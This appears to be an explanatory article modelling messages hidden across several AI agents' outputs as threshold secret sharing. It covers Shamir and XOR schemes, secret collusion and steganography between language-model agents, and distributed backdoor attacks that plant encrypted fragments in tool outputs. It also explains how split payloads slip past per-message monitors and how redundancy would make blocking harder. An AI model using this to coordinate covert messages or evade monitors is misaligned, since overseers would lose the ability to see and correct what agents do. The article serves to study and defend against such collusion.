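# Hidden messages split across several AI agents, modelled as threshold secret sharing

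## What is threshold secret sharing, and how does it describe a message hidden across several agents?

Secret sharing is a cryptographic method for dividing a piece of information among several holders so that only a large enough group can recover it. In *threshold* secret sharing, any t of the n pieces are enough to recover the information, and any t − 1 reveal nothing about it. Adi Shamir and George Blakley independently developed such schemes in 1979, both to protect cryptographic keys.

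The same mathematics describes a security problem in systems with several AI agents. A forbidden message can be split across several agents' outputs, so that an inspector who reads any single output finds nothing and only a reader with enough outputs can rebuild the message. The hidden message is the *payload*, each piece is a *share*, and t is the *threshold*. The *dealer* is whoever or whatever makes the shares, and a *reader* is any agent, program or person that receives messages and could combine them.

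### Systems of language-model agents

A language model writes by continuing the text before it, called its *context*. An agent is a language model run in a loop with *tools*, ordinary programs that can, for example, search a mailbox or run code. The model writes a request, a program carries it out, and the result goes into the context before the model writes again.

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) defines a multi-agent system as a network of two or more autonomous agents that make their own decisions, may hold private information, and affect one another through messages or changes to a shared environment. Many of these systems have a hierarchy. One agent, the *orchestrator* (also called a manager or planner), breaks the user's task into sub-tasks, hands each to a *worker* with its own tools and context, and merges the workers'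 reports into an answer. A *monitor*, which can be a program, another language model or a person, watches the traffic for misuse. Monitors commonly check one message, tool output or step at a time (Hu and Wang, 2026, *When Local Monitors Miss Compositional Harm*).

Which shares an agent can combine depends largely on its context. *Secret Collusion among AI Agents* (Motwani, Baranchuk and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes an agent's local knowledge, which is whatever its context contains, from its global knowledge, which training fixed in the network's parameters. Ten workers that run the same model have the same global knowledge. But a new share in one worker's report is local knowledge, and a second worker can use it only if it reaches that worker's context.

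### Hiding that a message exists, and hiding what it says

*The Prisoners’ Problem and the Subliminal Channel* (Simmons, 1984) introduced the scenario that became standard in the study of covert communication. Two prisoners want to plan an escape, but the warden reads every letter between them and will put both in solitary confinement if he finds anything that looks like a code. Encryption doesn't help, because the warden would recognise the ciphertext as a code. They have to hide the plan in letters that look ordinary. Hiding a message this way is called *steganography*, and the ordinary-looking text or action that hides it is called the *cover*.

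*Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (2026) treats detection as a statistical test of whether the messages follow the distribution that innocent agents would produce or the one that a hidden payload induces. If the two distributions are identical, no test on the messages does better than guessing, however capable the inspector is.

A scheme can hide that a message exists without hiding what it says, or the reverse. For example, *Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems* (2008) describes a method that needs no secret key. An observer who knows the method can extract the hidden string from the cover, but she cannot tell whether it is a message or random noise, because innocent covers yield strings of the same kind. This works only if the string looks like a run of fair coin flips, so a plain English sentence would reveal that a message was there.

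Secret sharing protects a message's content but does not hide that a message is being sent. If a dealer split a payload correctly but sent the shares as bare rows of digits, a warden could confiscate all of them without understanding any. Hiding the whole payload in a single excellent cover makes it inconspicuous, but anyone who learns to read that cover gets all of it. The split messages discussed here combine secret sharing with concealment.

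### Two shares

In a small example, the payload is the four bits s = 1011. The dealer flips a coin four times to get the first share, r = 0110. The second share is s XOR r = 1101, which has a 0 wherever s and r agree and a 1 wherever they differ. A reader with both shares can XOR them to recover the payload, since 0110 XOR 1101 = 1011.

A reader who holds only r learns nothing about the payload, because the dealer chose r's four bits by coin flip without looking at the payload. A reader who holds only the second share, 1101, also learns nothing, even though the dealer used the payload to compute it. If the payload were 0000, r would have to be 1101, and if it were 1111, r would have to be 0010. Each of the sixteen possible payloads requires exactly one value of r, and all sixteen values were equally likely. Neither share can be singled out as the message or the key.

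*On Secret Sharing Systems* (Karnin, Greene and Hellman, 1983) describes the XOR scheme for n shares. The dealer picks n − 1 shares at random and computes the last from those shares and the secret, so all n are needed to recover it. The paper's example is a key backed up on punch cards in safe deposit boxes. If every box holds an identical copy, the key survives when silverfish eat one card, but a thief needs to open only one box. With the XOR scheme, the thief must open every box, but the key is permanently lost if any card is destroyed.

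Cutting a secret into pieces is different from threshold secret sharing. If a dealer cuts the four-bit secret 1011 in half and sends 10 in one message and 11 in another, a reader needs both messages to recover the secret, but either one alone narrows the sixteen possible secrets to four. Much of what people loosely call splitting is cutting, and the guarantees below do not hold for it.

### Shamir's scheme

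Shamir (1979), in *How to Share a Secret*, looked for a scheme between giving every participant a copy of the secret and requiring all n participants to recover it. He began with a textbook puzzle in which eleven scientists want a cabinet that opens only when at least six of them are present. With metal locks, each group of five needs a lock that none of its members can open but every other scientist can. There are 462 groups of five, so the cabinet needs 462 locks. Each scientist carries 252 keys, one for every lock except those meant to stop a group that includes him.

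Sharing a secret with numbers is far more efficient. It takes two points to determine a straight line and, in general, t points to determine a polynomial of degree at most t − 1; fewer points are not enough. The dealer therefore picks such a polynomial, with the payload as its constant term and the other coefficients chosen at random, and gives out points on the curve as shares.

The scheme works modulo a prime p larger than both the payload and n, so each result is replaced by its remainder after division by p. For example, with p = 11, a payload of 7 and a threshold of 2 out of 3, the dealer needs one random coefficient. If the dealer draws 3, then f(x) = 7 + 3x. This gives f(1) = 10, f(2) = 13, which leaves remainder 2, and f(3) = 16, which leaves remainder 5. The shares are therefore (1, 10), (2, 2) and (3, 5). Nobody receives the point at x = 0, because f(0) is the payload.

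A reader who holds (1, 10) and (2, 2) finds the slope first: 2 − 10 = −8, and −8 is the same as 3 modulo 11. Stepping back from x = 1 to x = 0 gives 10 − 3 = 7. The pair (1, 10) and (3, 5) works as well. The height changes by −5, which equals 6 modulo 11, over a distance of 2, so the slope is again 3 and the payload again 7. (Division always works out modulo a prime, and this is the reason for choosing one.)

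Now take a reader who holds only (1, 10). Through this point and each candidate payload there runs exactly one line:

| Candidate payload | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope it requires | 10 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The dealer chose the slope uniformly at random from the whole numbers 0 to 10, so the share is equally likely under each of the eleven possible payloads. Shamir's general proof extends the argument in this table from one known point to t − 1.

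The secrecy depends on two details. The dealer must allow a slope of 0, even though a flat line puts the payload itself into every share. If the dealer excluded 0, the holder of (1, 10) would know that the payload is not 10. The arithmetic must also be modular. With ordinary whole numbers, the second share would be (2, 13), where 13 is the payload plus twice the slope. Since twice any whole number is even, the holder would know that the payload is odd.

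Blakley used geometry instead. Each share describes a hyperplane, the equivalent of a plane in higher dimensions, and the secret is the point where the hyperplanes meet. Karnin and colleagues credit him with publishing first. Their own linear construction includes Shamir's polynomials as a special case.

### Perfect secrecy and its price

Information theory gives "learns nothing" an exact meaning. The entropy of the payload, H(S) = −Σ p(s) log₂ p(s), measures in bits how uncertain a reader is about it before seeing anything; for eleven equally likely payloads it is about 3.46 bits. H(S | A) is the average uncertainty that remains once the reader has seen the shares in A. A threshold scheme has to meet two conditions:

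- H(S | any t shares) = 0
- H(S | fewer than t shares) = H(S)

The second condition is *perfect secrecy*, which means that the payload is statistically independent of the observed shares (Capocelli, De Santis and colleagues, 1993, *On the Size of Shares for Secret Sharing Schemes*). The example modulo 11 meets this condition because the random slope makes the share at x = 1 equally likely to be any number from 0 to 10, whatever the payload is, so seeing a 10 there does not favour one payload over another.

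Perfect secrecy means that t − 1 shares add nothing to what a reader already knows or suspects about the payload. A reader who suspects from the surrounding task that only two payloads are worth sending will suspect this exactly as strongly after seeing the shares. Someone with enough computing power might break a cipher, but even a far more capable monitor would learn nothing about the payload from the same t − 1 shares.

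Shares cannot be made arbitrarily short. Karnin and colleagues prove that every share must have at least as much entropy as the secret. A reader with t − 1 shares still has H(S) bits of uncertainty about the payload, and one more share reduces that to zero. The last share therefore supplies H(S) bits of information, so its own entropy must be at least H(S). Any share could be the last, so the bound holds for all of them. Counting the possible values leads to the same conclusion. With t − 1 shares fixed, every payload is still possible and each needs a different value of the final share, so there must be at least as many share values as payloads.

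In perfect secret sharing, each share must be at least as large as the secret, so dividing a message among ten agents does not reduce the room needed in each, as cutting it into ten pieces would. *Recursive Secret Sharing for Distributed Storage and Information Hiding* (2010) gives the total size of the shares as b · n for a secret of size b split into n shares. The following application to agents is derived from that total and is not a result from the paper. Suppose a dealer wants to share a 128-bit key so that any three of five agents can recover it. Each agent's output must hide at least 128 bits, for a total of at least 640. If an agent's report can hide only 20 bits without looking strange, one report cannot hold a share. The dealer must then choose a much smaller payload or use several reports for each share, and an observer could notice the extra traffic.

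Two variants of secret sharing make the shares smaller. In *computational* secret sharing, the dealer encrypts the payload, divides the ciphertext into pieces, and applies secret sharing only to the short key. Secrecy then depends on the strength of the cipher. *Ramp schemes* save space by giving up the sharp threshold. A group below a lower limit learns nothing, a group above an upper limit learns everything, and between the limits, larger groups learn more of the payload.

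A small ramp scheme is easy to build from the same parts. Let the payload be two digits modulo 11, say 7 and 3, and let the dealer add one random digit, 4, to form f(x) = 7 + 3x + 4x². The shares at x = 1, 2 and 3 are 3, 7 and 8. One share reveals nothing about the payload, because the random digit masks it. With the shares at 1 and 2, a reader can cancel the random digit and learn that three times the first payload digit plus twice the second equals 5 modulo 11. This cuts the possible pairs from 121 to 11, which removes half of the uncertainty, measured in digits. A third share determines both digits. Each share is a single digit, half as long as the payload.

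### How many shares to withhold

A reader cannot reconstruct the message from t − 1 or fewer of the n shares, so preventing reconstruction requires keeping at least n − t + 1 shares from reaching the reader.

| Scheme | Shares a reader needs | Shares to withhold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 (plain copies) | 1 | 5 |
| 2 of 5 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 of 5 | 5 | 1 |

Shamir saw this as a feature. If a company's executives must pool their shares to sign a cheque, a suitable choice of t and n lets a large enough majority approve a payment and a large enough minority block it. For his key backups he recommended n = 2t − 1, so that the key can be recovered after t − 1 shares are lost and stays secret if t − 1 are stolen. When the payload is contraband, this redundancy makes the defender's job harder, because each spare share the dealer adds raises by one the number the defender has to stop.

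The rule counts only distinct shares from the same polynomial, so ten copies of (1, 10) count as one share. Shamir noted that a dealer can draw a new polynomial with the same constant term, and shares from the old polynomial then do not combine with shares from the new one. With a ramp scheme, the rule prevents only full recovery. In the example with three digits, withholding one of the three shares stops a reader from rebuilding the whole payload but still reveals half of it. The reader learns nothing only if two shares are withheld. All this assumes that the defender knows t and n, which a dealer has no reason to publish.

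### Dealer, shares and readers among agents

Secret sharing was used to send messages before language-model agents existed. *Recursive Secret Sharing* describes a sender who divides a message and sends the pieces over parallel channels, so that an eavesdropper may have to compromise k of the n channels. *A Steganographic Design Paradigm for General Steganographic Objectives* (2017) formally defines distributed steganography and criticises earlier work that split messages between several media on the intuition that splitting lowers the chance of detection. The criticism also applies to agents, because splitting a payload protects its content from anyone with too few shares but puts hidden data in n places instead of one.

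Suppose an orchestrator has three workers whose reports carry the hidden shares (1, 10), (2, 2) and (3, 5). A monitor that reads one report at a time never holds more than one share, so it would learn nothing about the payload even if it could extract that share perfectly. The orchestrator receives all three reports as part of its ordinary job, which puts it over the threshold of two. If the system passes the first worker's report to the second worker as background, the second worker also has enough shares to recover the payload.

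A reader's *exposure set* is all the shares that can reach it, whether directly, through relays or through storage. Under a threshold scheme, the reader can rebuild the payload if its exposure set contains at least t distinct shares, and otherwise it learns nothing about the payload from them. The second worker here wrote one of the three shares, so a designer who wants to stop it from rebuilding the payload has to keep both of the others from it. This mapping is derived from the definitions and assumes that the reader can find the shares, extract them from their covers and tell which is which (Shamir's recovery step needs the x-values as well as the heights). Reconstruction does not always depend on a simple count. The general notion is an *access structure*, the list of all sets of shares that suffice to rebuild the payload.

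The threshold t is the number of shares needed to recover the message, which can differ from the number of agents needed to supply them. Shamir suggested giving a company's president three shares, each vice-president two and each executive one, so that with t = 3 the president can sign alone. Likewise, if one agent sends three messages with a different share in each, a reader who sees only that agent's output may have enough shares to recover the hidden message.

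*Early Detection of Distributed Backdoors in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) describes an attack called Collaborative Shadows, which shows who can fill these roles in practice. A manager agent distributes sub-tasks to specialised sub-agents with tools. An attacker has poisoned some of the tools, so when the sub-agents call them, four tool outputs each contain an encrypted fragment of malicious code. After the run, a program outside the agents retrieves the fragments from their combined memory, decrypts them and reconstructs the code, which requires all four fragments.

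The dealer here is an outsider, and the reader is not an agent. The agents in between carry the fragments without taking part in the plan, because an encrypted fragment is noise to them and contains no instruction to act on. A designer who looks only for agents that conspire would miss this arrangement. Threshold secret sharing describes the recovery well, since all four fragments are needed (t = n = 4), but it describes the secrecy less well, because here secrecy comes from the encryption. Someone with the decryption key and a single fragment could presumably read that part of the code, whereas under Shamir's scheme no key makes a single share readable.

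### From secret collusion to split payloads

Early research on hidden communication between language-model agents dealt mostly with whole messages. Motwani and colleagues formalised *secret collusion*, in which agents coordinate against the system designer's rules and use steganography to make the coordination look innocuous. Their model has a network of agents, a communication channel for every possible group, and a monitor that may read the channels, inspect the agents' internal states, or intervene. They also show why secret collusion could arise without anything like malice. If collusion helps the agents reach their goals and only detected collusion is penalised, secret collusion scores higher than both honest work and open collusion.

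Motwani and colleagues' formal treatment centres on a sender and a receiver, who must share rules for encoding and decoding messages. In their experiments, pairs of GPT-4 agents got a hidden message past an overseer about 26% of the time. The researchers concluded that models of that generation lacked the more advanced techniques, so monitoring and standard security measures would probably contain the risk.

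That conclusion is now dated, because *Despite Instructions* (2026) reports agents that received no code and improvised covert signalling through repeated interaction. Research has also moved from pairs of agents to groups. *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion* models k colluders among N agents and a monitor that observes only some of the N. Here k is the number of colluders, not a threshold. Hu and Wang study payloads split across agents, where a monitor can judge each fragment correctly and still miss the attack. In their tests, splitting alone did not defeat a monitor that reads one fragment at a time, because crude fragments still carry suspicious traces. Detection failed only once each fragment looked like ordinary traffic.

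These attacks use the simplest case of the model, where t equals n and every fragment is needed. In their main experiments, Hu and Wang cut a program into three consecutive fragments, and Collaborative Shadows needs all four of its fragments, so blocking any one leaves the program incomplete. If a dealer added redundancy by making t smaller than n, blocking one fragment would no longer be enough to stop the attack, but the dealer would have to fill more covers.

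## How well does the model fit what language-model agents do?

As of October 2026, no published study appears to apply threshold secret sharing explicitly to the outputs of language-model agents. Hu and Wang come closest with their formal treatment of split payloads, but they ask whether each fragment is harmless by itself and resembles ordinary traffic. Secret sharing instead requires that a fragment reveal nothing about the payload. The model's fit to real agents has therefore been argued but not yet measured. Checking it means finding out which of the model's assumptions an agent system meets.

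### Shares need a common source

Shamir's dealer computes all the shares from one random polynomial, which agents working separately don't have. A two-line proof shows that, even if every agent knows the payload, they cannot produce shares by each hiding a piece of it using only its own coin flips.

Let s be the payload and yᵢ the output of agent i, which depends only on s and on that agent's private randomness. For a fixed payload, nothing connects one agent's output with another's, so their probabilities multiply:

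P(y₁, …, yₙ | s) = P(y₁ | s) × … × P(yₙ | s)

With a threshold of two or more, each output alone must reveal nothing about the payload, which means that P(yᵢ | s) = P(yᵢ). Substituting this gives

P(y₁, …, yₙ | s) = P(y₁) × … × P(yₙ)

The probability of the full set of n outputs is the same for every payload, so a reader who collects them all learns nothing about the payload.

In the XOR scheme, the agents must know the same random bits as well as the payload. For example, two agents might both know the payload 1011. The first flips four coins and writes 0110. The second should write the payload XOR 0110, but it has not seen those flips, so it uses its own, 0011, and writes 1000. A reader who XORs the two outputs gets 1110, which is the payload masked by two unrelated random strings.

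Real outputs rarely reveal exactly nothing, so a graded version of the result is more useful. The mutual information I(S; Y) is the average number of bits by which seeing an output Y reduces a reader's uncertainty about the payload S. For agents without a common source,

I(S; Y₁, …, Yₙ) ≤ I(S; Y₁) + … + I(S; Yₙ)

Without a common source of randomness, the agents' outputs together reveal at most the sum of what each reveals alone, because the joint entropy of the outputs is at most the sum of their separate entropies, while for a fixed payload the entropies add exactly. Ten agents that each leak a hundredth of a bit therefore leak at most a tenth of a bit together. With secret sharing, each output can reveal nothing on its own while the full set reveals the entire payload.

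The common source also has a minimum size. Take two shares that are both needed, and expand the information that the first share carries about the payload and the second share together, in two ways:

- I(Y₁; S, Y₂) = I(Y₁; S) + I(Y₁; Y₂ | S) = I(Y₁; Y₂ | S)
- I(Y₁; S, Y₂) = I(Y₁; Y₂) + I(Y₁; S | Y₂) ≥ H(S)

The first line uses the fact that one share reveals nothing about the payload. The second uses the fact that a reader who already has Y₂ learns the whole payload from Y₁. Together they show that, even for a fixed payload, the two outputs must have at least H(S) bits in common, and only the common source can supply those bits. Two agents that split a 128-bit key therefore need at least 128 bits of shared randomness, so a vague understanding between them is not enough.

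If the complete set of outputs reveals the payload, a reader who knows the agents' shared randomness can learn something about the payload from at least one output alone. This is because the derivation above also applies to that reader: if each single output revealed nothing to them, all the outputs together would reveal nothing either. In the example modulo 11, anyone who knows that the slope is 3 can take the single share (1, 10) and subtract 3 from 10 to get the payload, 7. A record of the agents' shared random values could therefore help an inspector as much as a second share.

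### Where agents get a common source

A dealer outside the system can choose shares that fit together. *Conjunctive Prompt Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Arif, Lou and Zheng, 2026) studies an attacker who puts a phrase in the user's request and a second piece of text in the hidden instructions of one remote agent. Each looks harmless alone, and the harmful behaviour appears only if the system routes the phrase to that agent. Because one attacker chose both pieces, the agents did not have to agree on anything.

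An orchestrator can also be the dealer, since it writes every worker's sub-task and could include a share in each. The textbook dealer described in *S3CDM* (Chum, Lu and colleagues, 2026) hands out the shares, then discards the secret and all the shares. By default, an agent keeps the payload and the shares in its context, and perhaps also in the logs of any tool it used for the arithmetic, until something deletes them. A designer who keeps those records has the whole payload in one place.

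Agents can also communicate beforehand without any special channel. *PRISM* (2026), a paper on leaked secrets, models a pipeline whose agents share one context. The first agent sees the task, and each later agent sees everything the previous agent saw plus that agent's output. The paper focuses on the risk that a password retrieved early becomes available to every later agent. An early agent's random string reaches every later agent in the same way, which is just as important for secret sharing. A file or tool that several agents use can also pass on such a string.

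Copies of one model are a weaker source. They share habits that help them settle on the same code without discussing it. Motwani and colleagues told GPT-4 that its partner was a copy of itself and asked it to choose a complex encoding scheme. Without communicating first, the copies chose the same scheme 20% of the time without sampling randomness and 16% of the time at the ordinary setting. *Despite Instructions* found the same kind of prior agreement in GPT-5.6 Sol. When asked separately to match four values with four weather descriptions, senders and receivers both favoured an order from clear skies to thunderstorms.

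A habit shared by copies of a model is not a random secret, because an inspector can run another copy and see which codes it favours. If two copies produce the same "random" string because they have the same context and no sampling randomness, a third copy run the same way will produce it too. To share a random secret, the copies still need something unpredictable that both can access and the inspector cannot.

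Agents that start without a common source can build one through repeated interaction. In *Despite Instructions*, a sender and receiver got one bit of feedback per round on whether the receiver had correctly inferred which of four connections was malicious. After 60 rounds, pairs of Sol agents were right 98.8% of the time. A receiver given the same messages without the history scored close to the 25% expected from guessing. The history thus worked as a common source that an inspector reading one message did not have.

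In *Tool Use Enables Undetectable Steganography in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Rippin, Marshall and colleagues (2026) conclude that the main barrier is now coordination between agents rather than skill at hiding messages. They sampled 100 plans from each model in each of eight settings and estimated how often two agents would independently choose fully compatible schemes. The agents often chose the same broad family of schemes but rarely matched in every detail, and when the scheme had to be undetectable, the estimated rate of complete agreement was zero. The models all came from Anthropic and had no tools in this experiment, and the researchers warn that a larger sample could include some matches.

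Agents that don't coordinate are less likely to choose the same convention as their number grows. Suppose agents choose independently among three incompatible conventions, with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. Two agents make the same choice with probability 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38, and five agents all do so with probability 0.5⁵ + 0.3⁵ + 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.03. This calculation extends Rippin and colleagues' measure for pairs to larger groups, and it suggests that spontaneous secret sharing among many agents is much less likely than a hidden exchange between two. A dealer mostly removes this obstacle, because the dealer and the reader can settle everything in advance and agents that only carry shares don't need to agree on anything.

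A designer can therefore intervene when messages are written as well as when they are read. Workers have fewer ways to coordinate if they cannot see one another's output before they write, share no writable file and start each task with a fresh history. If they need a common brief, the designer can keep a copy of it and of any random values that a tool gives to more than one worker. Isolating workers in this way makes their work harder, because agents on the same project usually have to know some of the same things.

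### Three kinds of split payload

The holder of a single true share learns nothing about the payload from it, provided that the dealer's random numbers are uniform. Suppose a language model acts as dealer in the example modulo 11 and picks the slope itself instead of calling a random-number program, choosing 3 half the time. A reader who knows this and sees (1, 10) can assign the payload 7 a probability of one half instead of one in eleven. The scheme's arithmetic is still correct, but its secrecy is largely lost. An agent that runs code can easily avoid this mistake.

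Slices of an encrypted text give a weaker guarantee, because without the key a slice is unreadable only as long as the cipher holds. Rebuilding the text takes the key and every slice. Collaborative Shadows, the distributed backdoor described earlier, is the main example among language-model agents. In the original design (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025), the sub-agents all run the same underlying model and share a pool of tools. The attacker numbers the components of the malicious program and plants them in the shared tools and in tools private to individual agents. Each component must appear exactly once during the run, and an outside program collects them and checks that the sequence is complete before joining them.

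Zhu and colleagues tested the design with five models on two sets of 100 tasks. The attack succeeded 95% to 100% of the time, and the agents completed their ordinary tasks about as often as they did without the attack. The success rate depended partly on the wording of the task, because the attacker added a sub-task that steered one agent towards the tool holding the main component.

This design differs from secret sharing in two ways. The attacker encrypts each component separately and puts all the stolen data in the main component. The other components contain the surrounding code. Someone with the key can read the stolen data from the main component alone, though running the program takes all of them. A defender who counted only the components needed to run the program would therefore set the wrong limit.

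The re-implementation in *Early Detection of Distributed Backdoors in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* is closer to the model because the attacker encrypts the whole program and then slices the ciphertext. But a person with the key could still read most of a long slice. In the cipher mode the paper names, they could decrypt each block using only its ciphertext and the previous block's, so only the text at the edges of the slice would be missing. In both versions, the key comes from the attacker's task instruction. An operator would normally have that instruction on record but would still have to realise that it serves as a key.

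The remaining kind of payload is a set of plain facts that become sensitive when someone combines them. Suppose a company is secretly planning to buy one of eight firms. One agent sees a travel booking that rules out the four firms in other cities. A second handles an invoice from a law firm that works only for listed companies, which fits four of the eight, and a third has a calendar entry that fits a different set of four. If only one firm fits all three facts, a reader with all of them knows the target. A reader with one fact still has four candidates, and a reader with two facts has perhaps two. Every piece is ordinary readable text, so nobody has to extract anything from a cover.

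Most such facts resemble a ramp scheme more than a threshold scheme, since each one removes some of the uncertainty. A few come close to true shares. For example, suppose three of a firm's 50 employees have a certain illness. One agent has a sick-leave report that lists the three by staff number, and another has the directory that matches numbers with names. A reader who already knows that three of the 50 are ill gives each employee a 6% chance of being one of them. Neither document alone changes that figure, but together they reveal who the three are. The personnel office that assigned the numbers unknowingly acted as the dealer, and the arbitrary numbering was the common source.

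The pieces can also be tasks. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) describes decomposition attacks, in which someone splits a harmful goal into sub-tasks that would each pass a filter, and reports that mixing in unrelated harmless sub-tasks makes the goal harder to recognise. Hu and Wang mention another variant, in which true statements combine to create a misleading belief. Arif and colleagues' attack is also closer to these cases than to one using true shares. They tested whether the phrase or the hidden instructions alone would trigger the harmful behaviour, but a piece that doesn't trigger it can still reveal a good deal about the plan to a careful reader.

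Measures against a common source do little when the agents' outputs are plain facts. The derivation assumed that each output alone reveals nothing, but a plain fact usually reveals something. The agents also need no agreement or random bits, because the events the facts describe already connect those facts. A designer can only control who sees which facts together.

### Lost, altered and reworded pieces

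In the mathematical model, every share arrives exactly as the dealer made it, but in an agent system a worker may never call the tool that holds a piece, or a router may send the piece to the wrong agent. In Arif and colleagues' model, the router works partly at random, so the attacker's chance of success depends on the probability that the phrase arrives multiplied by the probability that the hidden instructions then work.

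If each of n shares arrives independently with probability p, the probability that a reader gets at least t of them is the sum of C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ for k from t to n, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k shares out of n. For five shares:

| Scheme | p = 50% | p = 70% | p = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 3% | 17% | 59% |
| 4 of 5 | 19% | 53% | 92% |
| 3 of 5 | 50% | 84% | 99% |

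A threshold below n tolerates the loss of some shares because any set of shares that meets the threshold can recover the message. Shamir wanted this for key backups, and *Consensus with Preserved Privacy against Neighbor Collusion* (2020) likewise notes that in uses such as missile launch codes, the message must be protected from loss as well as disclosure.

Known attacks on agents need every piece, so they lack the protection of spare pieces. In the *Early Detection* experiments, tools released at least one slice in 981 runs, and 428 of those runs (44%) ended with a working program. The success rate ranged from about 15% for the least susceptible of the five models to 72% for the most susceptible. If independent loss of slices had caused every failure, each slice would have survived about 81% of the time, since 0.81 to the fourth power is roughly 0.43. Under the same assumption, a scheme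 that needed any three of four pieces would have succeeded in about 84% of runs. That is an upper estimate, because some of the 553 failed runs may have produced complete programs that didn't execute, which spare pieces would not fix. Still, current attacks are fragile because their designers chose to require every piece, and a defender shouldn't count on that lasting.

If the pieces are plain facts, losing one removes only that fact. A reader of the takeover clues who never sees the calendar entry can still narrow the candidates to two firms, and may find the missing clue repeated in somebody's email.

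Altering a true share does more damage than losing it. Suppose the shares are (1, 10), (2, 2) and (3, 5), and something along the way changes the second to (2, 3). A reader who combines it with (1, 10) computes a slope of 4 and a payload of 6. The true payload is 7, but nothing in the calculation reveals the mistake. A reader with all three shares gets payloads of 6, 7 and 10 from the different pairs, so one share must be wrong, but the reader can't tell which. A fourth share from the original line, (4, 8), identifies the altered one, because (1, 10), (3, 5) and (4, 8) all lie on one line and (2, 3) does not. *Distributing and Obfuscating Firewalls via Oblivious Bloom Filter Evaluation* (2018) uses this property of Shamir's scheme to detect participants who tamper with their shares and, when enough others take part, to identify them.

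In general, a reader needs t + 1 shares to notice one altered share and t + 2 to correct it. One spare share is enough to make up for a lost one. A defender therefore causes more trouble by rewriting a message than by dropping it, unless the reader can tell which messages were rewritten.

When slices are encrypted in the cipher mode used in the re-implementation, a changed character garbles its own block and damages the next, but the rest decrypts normally. That damage can be enough to stop a program from running. The sequence numbers in the original design let the collecting program detect a missing component but not replace it.

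Rewording happens all the time in agent systems, because orchestrators summarise their workers' reports. A summary will probably destroy a share that depends on exact wording. Plain facts are the most likely of the three kinds of share to survive, because their meaning carries the share and a faithful summary has to keep that meaning. Collaborative Shadows avoids the problem in another way, because the collecting program takes the components from stored tool outputs, which no agent has reworded.

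Rewording is only a partial defence, even where the wording carries the message. In *Despite Instructions*, rewording disrupted channels that agents had already established. But when a paraphraser rewrote every message from the first exchange onwards, all three pairs of agents still learned to communicate. They were passing one of four values and had many rounds to find a signal that survived the rewriting. A share of a 128-bit key would need far more room, and a single wrong bit would make the recovered key wrong.

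The reader can also make mistakes. In *Beyond End-to-End Recovery*, Tailor, Pan and colleagues (2026) gave three models the same 158 texts with hidden messages and the rules for decoding them. Gemini 3.5 Flash recovered 157 messages, GPT-5.4 mini 19 and Claude Haiku 4.5 one. In another test, the researchers changed the hidden message by a single character. Gemini returned the original message in 44 of 58 cases and the changed message in only four. One explanation is that Gemini partly guessed, and so returned a plausible message instead of an odd one.

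This kind of guessing can repair a damaged word but not a true share, because every value of a share is equally plausible and the reader needs the exact digits. A model that reads shares unaided would probably fail often. One that can run a short program only has to extract the digits correctly, since the program does the arithmetic.

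## What can an inspector learn from one message, and from all of them together?

An inspector looking for a split payload can read single messages, pool them, watch what the recipient does next, or examine the agents' internal states. When the pieces are true shares, the mathematics determines how much reading and pooling can reveal. The pieces researchers have tested on language-model agents are cruder, and most successful detection so far relies on the traces those pieces leave.

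### No bits from either share, one bit from the pair

Let the payload S be a single random bit, which the dealer splits by XOR into a random share R and the share S XOR R. The mutual information between the payload and the shares is then:

- I(S; R) = 0
- I(S; S XOR R) = 0
- I(S; R, S XOR R) = 1

An inspector who scores each message separately and adds up the scores gets zero, even if the payload is a thousand bits long. Information theorists call information that exists only in the combination *synergy*. Agents without a common source of randomness never reveal more together than the sum of what each reveals alone, so finding more than that sum points to a dealer or to shared random values.

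*Partial information decomposition*, a framework that Williams and Beer proposed in 2010, sorts what several variables reveal about a target. Some information is unique to one variable, some is shared because each variable has it, and some is synergistic. With two messages, the sorting looks like this:

| How the dealer spreads the payload | Bits from the first message | Bits from the second | Bits from both | Kind of information |
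|---|---|---|---|---|
| One bit, copied into both | 1 | 1 | 1 | shared |
| Two bits, cut in half | 1 | 1 | 2 | unique |
| One bit, split by XOR | 0 | 0 | 1 | synergistic |
| Two bits, one copied and one split by XOR | 1 | 1 | 2 | one bit shared, one synergistic |

The cut payload and the mixed one have identical totals, but an inspector with a single message faces a different situation in each case. In the mixed case, both messages reveal the same bit, and neither reveals anything about the other bit. Totals can therefore fail to show synergy when there is an equal amount of repetition.

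*Secret Sharing and Shared Information* (Rauh, 2017) uses secret sharing to test the decomposition framework, because a perfect scheme makes it completely clear who knows what. Each term corresponds to one access structure, and in a perfect scheme only the term for its own access structure is nonzero. In a 2-of-3 scheme, for example, all the information is in the term for "any two of the three holders".

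A problem arises when the same participants hold shares of two independent secrets. Rauh adds the natural requirement that a group should know exactly those secrets it can rebuild. He proves that no measure can satisfy both this requirement and Williams and Beer's axioms without assigning a negative amount of information to some systems.

His counterexample uses two coin flips and their XOR, with all three values as the target. The target contains only two bits of information, since any two of the values determine the third. The first value is available both to its own holder and to the other two holders together, so the term for that arrangement is one bit. The same is true of the second and third values. Those three terms add up to three bits, so the term for "any two of the three" has to be −1 or lower for the total to be two.

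Rauh is sceptical of simply accepting negative terms and suggests that the framework may lack a place for *higher-order redundancy*. Any two of the three values are independent, yet the three together contain one bit less than three independent coin flips would. This one-bit difference is redundancy that no single value contains.

An inspector therefore shouldn't rely on one synergy score for traffic that may carry several payloads at once. It is safer to measure how much a given set of messages reveals about a given payload. This quantity is never negative and is easy to interpret.

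### A complete set can still look random

An inspector who holds enough shares to rebuild the payload may still see nothing suspicious in them if the payload itself looks random, as an encryption key or encrypted text does. With the XOR scheme and a random four-bit payload, all 256 pairs of shares are equally likely, as they would be if two unrelated agents had each flipped four coins.

The same holds for any threshold in Shamir's scheme. The t coefficients of the polynomial and any t shares determine each other, so if every coefficient is uniformly random, the t shares are too. An inspector who has all t shares but lacks the decoding rule therefore can't find any dependence among them with any statistical test.

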